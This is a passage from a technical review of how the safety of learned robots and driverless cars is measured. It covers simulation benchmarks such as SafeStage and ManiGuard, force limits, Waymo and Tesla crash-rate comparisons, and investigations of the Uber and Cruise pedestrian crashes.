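A high success rate often applies only to the exact test setup. Checking this takes thousands of attempts, so researchers do it mostly in simulation. Many use LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which the best policies succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks but changes the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects.

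*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original tasks and 80.03% across 10,030 variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy with a higher overall score, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averages the results of six policies. Dashes mark results not given here.

| Success rate with a change in | *RoboSeed* | *ΔWAM* | *IndustrialVLA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 86.8% | 95.4% |
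| Background | 94.1% | 94.1% | – |
| Instruction | 83.9% | 91.2% | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.7% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Robot (mainly its starting pose) | 60.8% | 96.2% | 60.4% |
| Object layout | – | 58.4% | – |
| All variants together | 80.0% | 87.8% | – |

Changes in appearance usually affect performance much less than changes in geometry, probably because these policies learn which movement goes with which position in the image, and that relationship shifts when the camera moves. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests changes to the hardware setup, moving the camera at the highest severity reduced the success rate of eight models to 44.8% overall, while remounting the wrist camera left it at 89.0%. In a factory, a knocked camera bracket could therefore invalidate a trial result that had held under new lamps and repainted walls.

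The overall score does not show where a policy is weak. The policy in ΔWAM handles new starting poses far better than the one in RoboSeed but does slightly worse when the camera moves. As with scenario pass rates, the overall score also depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark includes.

LIBERO's training and test scenes are nearly identical, which makes high scores easier to reach. Yang and colleagues instead tested five policies, all trained only on recordings of real robots, on 120 tasks in new simulated scenes. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts and the next best in 15.5%. In ΔWAM's comparison, π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus.

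The simulator can also cause failures in simulated trials. Abuelsamen cites a policy that completed a task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts but 47 of 50 real ones. A lower success rate also does not necessarily mean more danger. For example, a robot that freezes when someone moves its camera fails its task without touching anything.

### Successful runs that break a safety rule

A success rate normally depends only on where the objects end up. In one run that Yang and colleagues recorded, the robot completed its task but also picked up an orange that it should have left alone. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks to measure how often robots succeed by unsafe means. Each task has a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. A robot that moves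 the can without first removing the bottle knocks the bottle over but is still counted as successful.

For run i, let Sᵢ be 1 if the robot reaches the goal and Vᵢ be 1 if it breaks the task's safety rule. Over N runs:

- Success rate = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ
- Violation rate = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ
- Safe success rate = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
- Unsafe success rate = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

Luo and colleagues ran four general-purpose policies 30 times on each task. They divided the tasks by the point at which the robot should have acted differently:

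| Hazard | Tasks | Success | Safe success | Violations | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present before the robot moves the object | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% | 87% |
| Arises during the movement | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% | 51% |
| Remains after the task | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% | 84% |
| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 69.7% | 71% |

The simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal so that the software can detect objects that fall late. In 240 runs that people also watched, the software detected 98.8% of the violations they saw, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct.

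Luo and colleagues designed every task to make the obvious action the wrong one, so the 71% is not an estimate for everyday work. It shows that these policies seldom detect such a hazard. When the instruction described the specific danger, safe success fell from 9.8% to 5.9% and the violation rate rose slightly to 71.6%. Unsafe success also fell, from 23.9% to 16.1%, because the policies completed fewer tasks. Tracking that number alone would wrongly suggest progress.

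### Robots that are safe because they do nothing

A low violation rate can be just as misleading. In SafeStage, the policy with the fewest violations after the task (39%) also had the lowest success rate (11%), probably because it seldom got as far as placing the object. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this effect directly in *ManiGuard*, using a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking a cup from among other tableware or closing a jar before lifting it. Each task appears in its original form and in four variants, which change the target object's colour, the wording of the instruction, the positions of objects or the room, giving 1,000 scenarios in total. The evaluation covers more than 23,000 runs.

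Software checks each run against rules written in temporal logic, a notation that can express the order of events. One rule forbids lifting the jar until it is closed. A robot that never moves obeys this rule forever. Peng and colleagues therefore count a run as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task, and call the share of runs without such contact the vacuous-safe share. The violation rate is then a product:

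violation rate = share of runs engaged × violation rate among engaged runs

For π0.5, before and after further training on safe demonstrations of the tasks, the figures were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 41% | 84% |
| Vacuous-safe | 59% | 16% |
| Violations among engaged runs | 54% | 21% |
| Violations among all runs | 22% | 18% |

Before this training, three policies broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of tasks. Between half and four fifths of their apparent safety came from never touching anything. Training lowered the violation rate among engaged runs for all three, but the overall violation rate for SmolVLA, a smaller model, rose from 17% to 37% because the robot did much more. Both rates matter to someone standing nearby, since the rate among engaged runs measures how carefully the robot works and the overall rate also depends on how much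 it works.

Among the trained policies, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule. This is far below SafeStage's 71%, but these policies had trained on safe demonstrations of the tasks, so the comparison does not show that one set of robots is safer. Within ManiGuard, success rates also did not reliably predict violations. Two policies each completed 32% of tasks, but one broke a rule in 24% of runs and the other in 18%.

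Peng and colleagues then ran three of the policies on a real arm, with 30 runs in each of 12 combinations of policy, task type and condition. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates, 0.88 for safe success rates and 0.09 for violation rates. With only 12 points, a 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible. In simulation, no policy broke a rule on the original version of one of the two task types, which left little variation to correlate. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only roughly, and an operator judged the real runs by eye. Even with these limitations, the results do not justify using these simulated violation rates to predict real ones.

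Both benchmarks also exclude people. A violation is usually a toppled, dropped or spilled object, or a step taken in the wrong order. SafeStage records any contact of at least 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-gram coin, so its contact counts don't measure injuries.

### Force and pressure limits near people

Contact force relates more directly to injury. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* describes limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises, and its impulse (the force added up over the duration of the contact). ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share space with people, sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body, with different values for brief impacts and clamping.

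A simple model shows why clamping needs its own limits. If a robot part with effective mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H at speed v, and the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

F = v √(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, moving at 0.5 metres per second, hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The peak force is about 100 newtons if the hand can move away. A hand resting against a table cannot recoil, so the reduced mass μ rises to 10 kg and the peak force rises to about 430 newtons.

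Engineers can use this relationship without knowing anything about the policy, because a conventional controller that caps the arm's speed also caps the impact force. This makes a force limit stronger evidence than a success rate from 20 trials. However, the speed cap limits only the force of the impact, and the motors may continue to push afterwards. If an arm is commanded to a point 2 mm beyond a surface and the combined stiffness is 50 newtons per millimetre, it presses with 100 newtons until something stops it. The survey describes controllers that make the arm yield like a spring, and filters that alter a policy's command before the force exceeds its limit. Both are hardest to design for the moment of contact, when the arm's dynamics change abruptly.

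The pressure a robot exerts on a person depends on the contact area as well as the force. A force of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres. An ordinary industrial arm has a fixed tool that engineers can measure in advance. A general-purpose robot may pick up a screwdriver, so a test with an empty gripper does not show how much pressure the robot could exert while holding one.

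Force limits also leave out how often contact happens. Injuries per hour equal contacts per hour multiplied by the chance that a contact injures someone, and a force test addresses only the second factor. It also does not cover a pan of hot oil the robot tips over, or a humanoid that falls on somebody. Limits based on healthy adults may also be too high for a child or a frail patient.

Mobile robots usually rely mainly on stopping before contact for protection. Gao and colleagues express this as a deadline that the total delay from sensor to brakes, including waits for the computer or the network, may exceed only with some small, stated probability. Rare long delays therefore matter more than the average delay. If one in 1,000 of a warehouse vehicle's braking decisions comes half a second late, twenty braking trials have a 98% chance of missing the fault. A log of every decision during an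 hour of ordinary driving, at ten decisions a second, would contain about 36 such delays.

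## Crash and injury records of deployed fleets

A fleet in public service accumulates far more exposure than any trial, and its failures injure real people. Its crash and injury records therefore measure harm more directly than almost any other evidence about a learned robot. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 82% fewer that injured anyone. These percentages depend on what Waymo counts as a crash and which human drivers it uses for comparison, and the 95% figure is based on only a handful of events.

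### How a crash-rate comparison works

The comparison needs four numbers:

relative rate = (robot crashes / robot miles) ÷ (human crashes / human miles)

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in its benchmark for human drivers. This comparison means little unless both crash counts cover the same kind of event and both mileages cover the same kind of driving.

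Crash statistics for automated vehicles and human drivers cover different events because they come from different records. Since 2021, companies that run automated vehicles in the US have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order. Until NHTSA amended the order in 2025, they had to file a report even if a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human crashes mostly enter the statistics through police reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

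An analyst can correct for unreported human crashes by raising the human count or lowering the robot's. Waymo raises the human count by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which amounts to dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' relative safety slightly. It also acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit every city.

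When comparing a fleet with human drivers, it is easy to count crashed vehicles for the fleet but crashes for the humans. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet that crashed as often as people do would have a rate of 3.3. Comparing that rate with 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

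Location matters just as much. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown needs a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet crashes three times per million miles, it looks slightly worse than human drivers when compared with the city average, but it crashes over a third less often than they would with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

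Waymo adjusts its benchmark for small areas of the map and leaves out freeways. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this could bias the comparison for or against the taxis, depending on how much of their driving is late at night.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data, which do not count untouched vehicles. The comparison therefore omits a crash in which a driverless car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it hit each other.

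### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had three. The city figures imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The same arithmetic gives the other counts. The intervals below use the Poisson distribution and treat the human rate as exact.

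| Event | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

One more serious crash would lower the 95% figure to 93%, and three more would lower it to 90%. Even an 85% reduction would be very large, so the conclusion that these cars have far fewer serious crashes does not depend on the exact count.

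Waymo's count could be missing a few such crashes, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year caused a suspected serious injury. That would be one crash, whereas Waymo counts none in Los Angeles up to June, but the crash may have happened after June.

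The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, and these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern at intersections. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The study was peer-reviewed, but Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo.

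Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people, but this is weak reassurance for rare types. Even in the data to June 2026, Waymo's cars had only nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% lower to 31% higher than expected.

### Reading the crash reports one by one

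IIHS, which US car insurers fund, instead limited the robots' count to crashes that a person would have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place. They judged from the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted an airbag deployment but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met this standard.

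Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years would have had about 200, so the reduction is 68%, or between about 59% and 75% when allowing for chance alone. The researchers' judgement adds some uncertainty, but it probably understates the reduction, since many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two figures cover different periods and correct for underreporting in opposite ways, so their agreement is partly luck. The agreement is still more reassuring than peer review of Waymo's own paper, because Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves what to count, although they had to take the mileage from Waymo.

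The study also helps to explain the front-to-rear crashes. A better driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but without mileage, nobody outside those companies can tell whether those counts are high. The researchers also consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because someone has to read every report.

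Judging a fleet by its crash records also requires readable descriptions of the crashes. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Tesla released unredacted reports on 17 robotaxi incidents, most of them minor, such as scraped curbs and clipped mirrors. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), Tesla again withheld the descriptions as confidential for four later crashes of test vehicles.

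### Two results for Austin

The two sources seem to contradict each other in Austin, where IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, but Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To the end of 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Event | Crash a person would report to police | Crash with any reported injury |
| Correction for underreporting | Removes minor robot crashes | Raises the human rate |
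| Result | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The small sample could explain most of the gap. Waymo began only limited operation in Austin in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. If, for illustration, it contained three crashes where human drivers would have had 2.9, the 95% interval would run from 79% fewer crashes to three times as many. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes against about 68 expected, for an interval of 71% to 92% fewer.

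The measured reduction also depends on which crashes are counted. Across all four cities in the IIHS study, it was 68% for police-reportable crashes and 81% for injury crashes. Minor crashes are more common than injury crashes, and other vehicles still hit a carefully driven car in heavy traffic.

The period also matters because Waymo has changed its software and service area since 2024. The cars may have become better at driving in Austin, but the early result is too imprecise to use as a baseline for confirming that. Someone deciding in early 2025 whether to let the service expand there had effectively no local evidence for or against it.

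Waymo's table also shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Austin, where its fleet had none and about 3.6 were expected at the human drivers' rate. By the rule of three, this supports a claim of at least 16% fewer. In the Atlanta area, the fleet also had none, but only 1.9 were expected, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### What the record can support about deaths

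Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Two of the crashes, in San Francisco and Arizona, happened in the places and period that the 271.3 million miles cover. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026.

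Two deaths put the rate below 2.3 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, by the Poisson bound. At the US rate in the RAND calculation, 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. The two deaths are consistent with a rate anywhere from 92% below the human rate to 2.4 times it. With two deaths, Waymo needs 578 million miles to claim a rate below the human one. With none, it would have needed 275 million and would now be within 4 million miles of that total.

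The RAND benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's record, which comes from city streets, because it covers all US roads, including freeways and rural highways. It counts deaths per mile, while Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. These measures differ because a collision that kills one person often involves two vehicles. A matched benchmark might be higher or lower than RAND's. Waymo has published one for fatal crashes but does not yet use it.

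The 95% reduction in serious crashes, which counts fatal and nonfatal crashes together, provides very little evidence about deaths. If about three of the 58 expected crashes would have been fatal, nearly all of the 55 that Waymo's cars avoided were crashes that people would have survived. Still, it would be surprising if cars that avoid so many serious crashes were worse than people at avoiding fatal ones.

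Waymo has some indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its researchers replaced a human driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but it can't find fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

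### Disengagements, crash totals and bare mileages

Before driverless services existed, the usual public measure was the disengagement, when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California has required companies that test with a driver aboard to report disengagements, and people used to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The rate of driver takeovers per mile depends mainly on what the company tells its drivers. Suppose company A tells them to take over at the slightest doubt. In 100,000 miles they take over 100 times, and one of those situations would have ended in a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car handles the situation. Over the same distance they take over ten times, and three of those situations would have ended in a crash. B's takeover rate is a tenth of A's, even though its cars would have crashed three times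 as often without the drivers. A company can also lower its rate by driving on easier roads.

Crash totals grow with the fleet, however well it drives. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stopped in 82. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives another total that a reader cannot interpret without knowing how far the cars drove.

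Crash rates per mile can be compared over time only if the reporting rule stays the same. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of this drop is probably real, but NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in between, so the 2026 figure leaves out scrapes that the 2023 figure included.

Fortune (2026) divided Tesla's 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles, getting one crash every 57,000 miles, and concluded that human drivers were four times safer by Tesla's own metrics. But the 14 crashes include minor contacts that people rarely report. If 22% of them were police-reportable, as in the IIHS study, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with roughly 4 for the human drivers in that study. This estimate is crude because it relies on very few crashes and the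 22% comes from other companies' cars. Safety monitors also rode in Tesla's cars, so the rate describes the car and monitor together.

In July 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's claim, which leaves "notable" undefined. Even if it meant no injuries, a fleet with the injury rate that Tesla later published for human drivers would have about a one in three chance of the same record over 380,000 miles.

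In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla's driverless counter was at 3.6 million miles in late October and rising by about half a million a week, which would have brought it to about 6.5 million by the announcement.

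### Tesla's robotaxi report

Tesla's own safety report, published in October 2026, is much more specific. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the report covers 3.1 million miles driven with no safety monitor aboard between 22 January and 18 October, and compares three counts with Tesla's estimates for human drivers. The last column gives the chance that a fleet with exactly the human rate would also have had a count of zero.

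| Event | Tesla's count | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person injured | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployed | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The last zero provides no useful evidence, because human drivers would probably have had none either. The airbag result supports a claim of at least 27% fewer deployments than with human drivers.

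The injury count looks strongest, but it includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded collision that Tesla describes, another vehicle struck an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the third vehicle went to hospital. If the 9.1 includes every injury collision involving a human-driven car, the two figures are not comparable. Typically only one driver in a two-car collision makes the first contact, so a comparable human figure might be nearer five. The robotaxis' count of zero would still be better, but by a smaller margin.

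Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, regardless of which vehicle hit which. Nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear, and other vehicles seem to do most of the hitting, so Tesla's rule would remove a large part of Waymo's 183. The counts of zero and 183 therefore aren't directly comparable, and the miles driven also differ by a factor of 87.

NHTSA's files allow a partial check. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them without a safety monitor aboard. One of the 24 sent somebody to hospital, and this may be the crash that Tesla excluded. Even with it counted, the driverless cars did better than Tesla's human benchmark, with one injury crash against 9.1 expected. That is 89% fewer, with an interval from 39% to almost 100%. The newsletter's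 crash counts come with no human benchmark, so they fall well short of supporting its headline.

The 24 crashes happened in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million, roughly double the rate at which Waymo now reports crashes in California. The fleets drive in different places and most of these crashes are scrapes (AutoGuide gives a median speed of 1 mph before the crash for all 43 crashes), so the higher rate is little more than a reason to look closer.

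In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff send the car guidance but do not steer it. Tesla's report rightly includes crashes under remote control for a claim about the service, but that record cannot support a claim about the software alone unless Tesla also publishes how many miles the operators drove.

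The report omits driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). TecnoAndroid also mentions that NHTSA is examining reports of robotaxis speeding near schools. None of those incidents led to a collision, so including them would not change the report's zero counts.

Tesla publishes a separate comparison of major collisions for the driver-assistance system in its private cars. It considers the closest match among the federal databases to be a sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. This is a sensible way to match severity, but the result again measures the driver and software together.

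### Objections to Waymo's comparison

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that it was not yet known whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study has since answered part of this question. It compares the same areas and years, but an equivalent trip would also need to be at the same hour, in a similar car and perhaps with a sober driver.

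Waymo replies that its benchmark includes every driver on purpose, because it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair, but they mean that Waymo can claim to be safer than the average mile of human driving, including miles driven drunk, and cannot use this record to claim that it is safer than a careful driver.

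In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Waymo's use of newer cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

Another objection is that driverless taxis often travel empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but no similar check exists for the three serious crashes.

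Waymo is less convincing when it argues that robotaxis would have to increase total driving by over 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes, because that does not follow from its figures. If its taxis replaced only human driving, they could cover 5.6 times the miles they replaced before injury crashes rose, but every mile that replaced a train journey would add some risk on the road. The net effect depends on how people would otherwise have travelled, which a crash rate does not measure.

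Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are likely quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only in the places where they are allowed to operate today. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, for example. Waymo's record also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and the company says that splitting them by version would leave too few miles for each. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco applies the conclusion only to the best systems and says nobody can yet make the same claim for the whole industry.

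### Warehouse vehicles, delivery robots and arms

Public records of this kind barely exist for robots other than road vehicles. US employers have to record injuries at work and the hours their staff worked, and they must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. These records can show that a robot hurt someone, but they do not include the hours the robots ran or how many people they encountered, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for the machine from them.

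Injuries per worker-hour can show whether a site became safer after robots arrived. Suppose a warehouse has 40 injuries per million worker-hours before it installs robots and 50 afterwards. If the robots bring shelves to the pickers faster, the extra injuries could be strained backs and shoulders, even if no vehicle touched anyone. A safety claim about collisions would miss these injuries, while a claim based on total injuries would attribute to the robots the effects of everything else that changed at the site.

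An operator could produce the missing figure from its own logs. A site with 200 vehicles, each running 6,000 hours a year, would need 25 years without a serious injury to reach the 30 million hours that the hypothetical warehouse claim requires. To reach that total sooner, operators would have to pool their records, using the same definition of injury and the same method of counting hours.

Choosing the benchmark is the harder part for a delivery robot on a pavement. Suppose a robot injures someone once per million kilometres and travels 2 km per delivery, while a van injures someone once per 500,000 km but travels only 0.8 km per delivery because it carries many parcels. The robot has half the van's injury rate per kilometre, but it causes 2 injuries per million deliveries, compared with 1.6 for the van. A city council that wants fewer people hurt should ask for the injury rate per delivery,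 and for the severity of the injuries, since a van can do much more damage than a small robot at walking pace.

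## What incident investigations reveal

Crash records show how often a fleet fails but rarely why. Investigators of a single incident can use the vehicle's recordings to reconstruct what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the scene and what the vehicle did. They can then look for a test that would have exposed the fault beforehand. In three well-documented cases, involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo, neither a detection score nor a crash rate would have exposed the fault.

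### Tempe: a pedestrian with no tracking history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a test driver aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software did. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away.

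| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
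| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions and lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, however, the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

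The second fault was in the braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber added this delay because it worried about false alarms, but a situation that already needs more than the permitted braking will usually be worse a second later. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

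Recall would have looked excellent in the Uber crash, since the car detected something where the pedestrian was almost the whole time. A better measure is warning time, which is how long before a conflict the software first predicts it, compared with how long the car needs to stop. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, but the software predicted the conflict only 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers could have measured warning time on a test track with people crossing away from crosswalks, some pushing bicycles.

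The NTSB named the test driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. The driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. No software metric would have covered her inattention, but the car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have measured how long its drivers looked away from the road.

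### San Francisco: moving again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' findings into a single timeline.

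The taxi had been tracking the woman for over half a minute. About five seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the software sent the braking command half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

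Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, arguing that the car had several warning signs, including a pedestrian stranded in traffic. He also notes that Exponent itself acknowledged that some drivers would have braked or swerved. His case is strongest for the last 0.78 seconds, when the taxi only needed to react to someone in its lane.

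The taxi's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. Its collision detector classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the software pulled the taxi over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. The taxi moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her legs throughout. The taxi stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Without the slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over.

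A collision count would record this crash as one collision whether or not the taxi moved afterwards. Many simulated tests would also miss the second movement because they end at the first contact, as the runs in the search for truck failures did. The fleet's record showed no sign of the problem either, since this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

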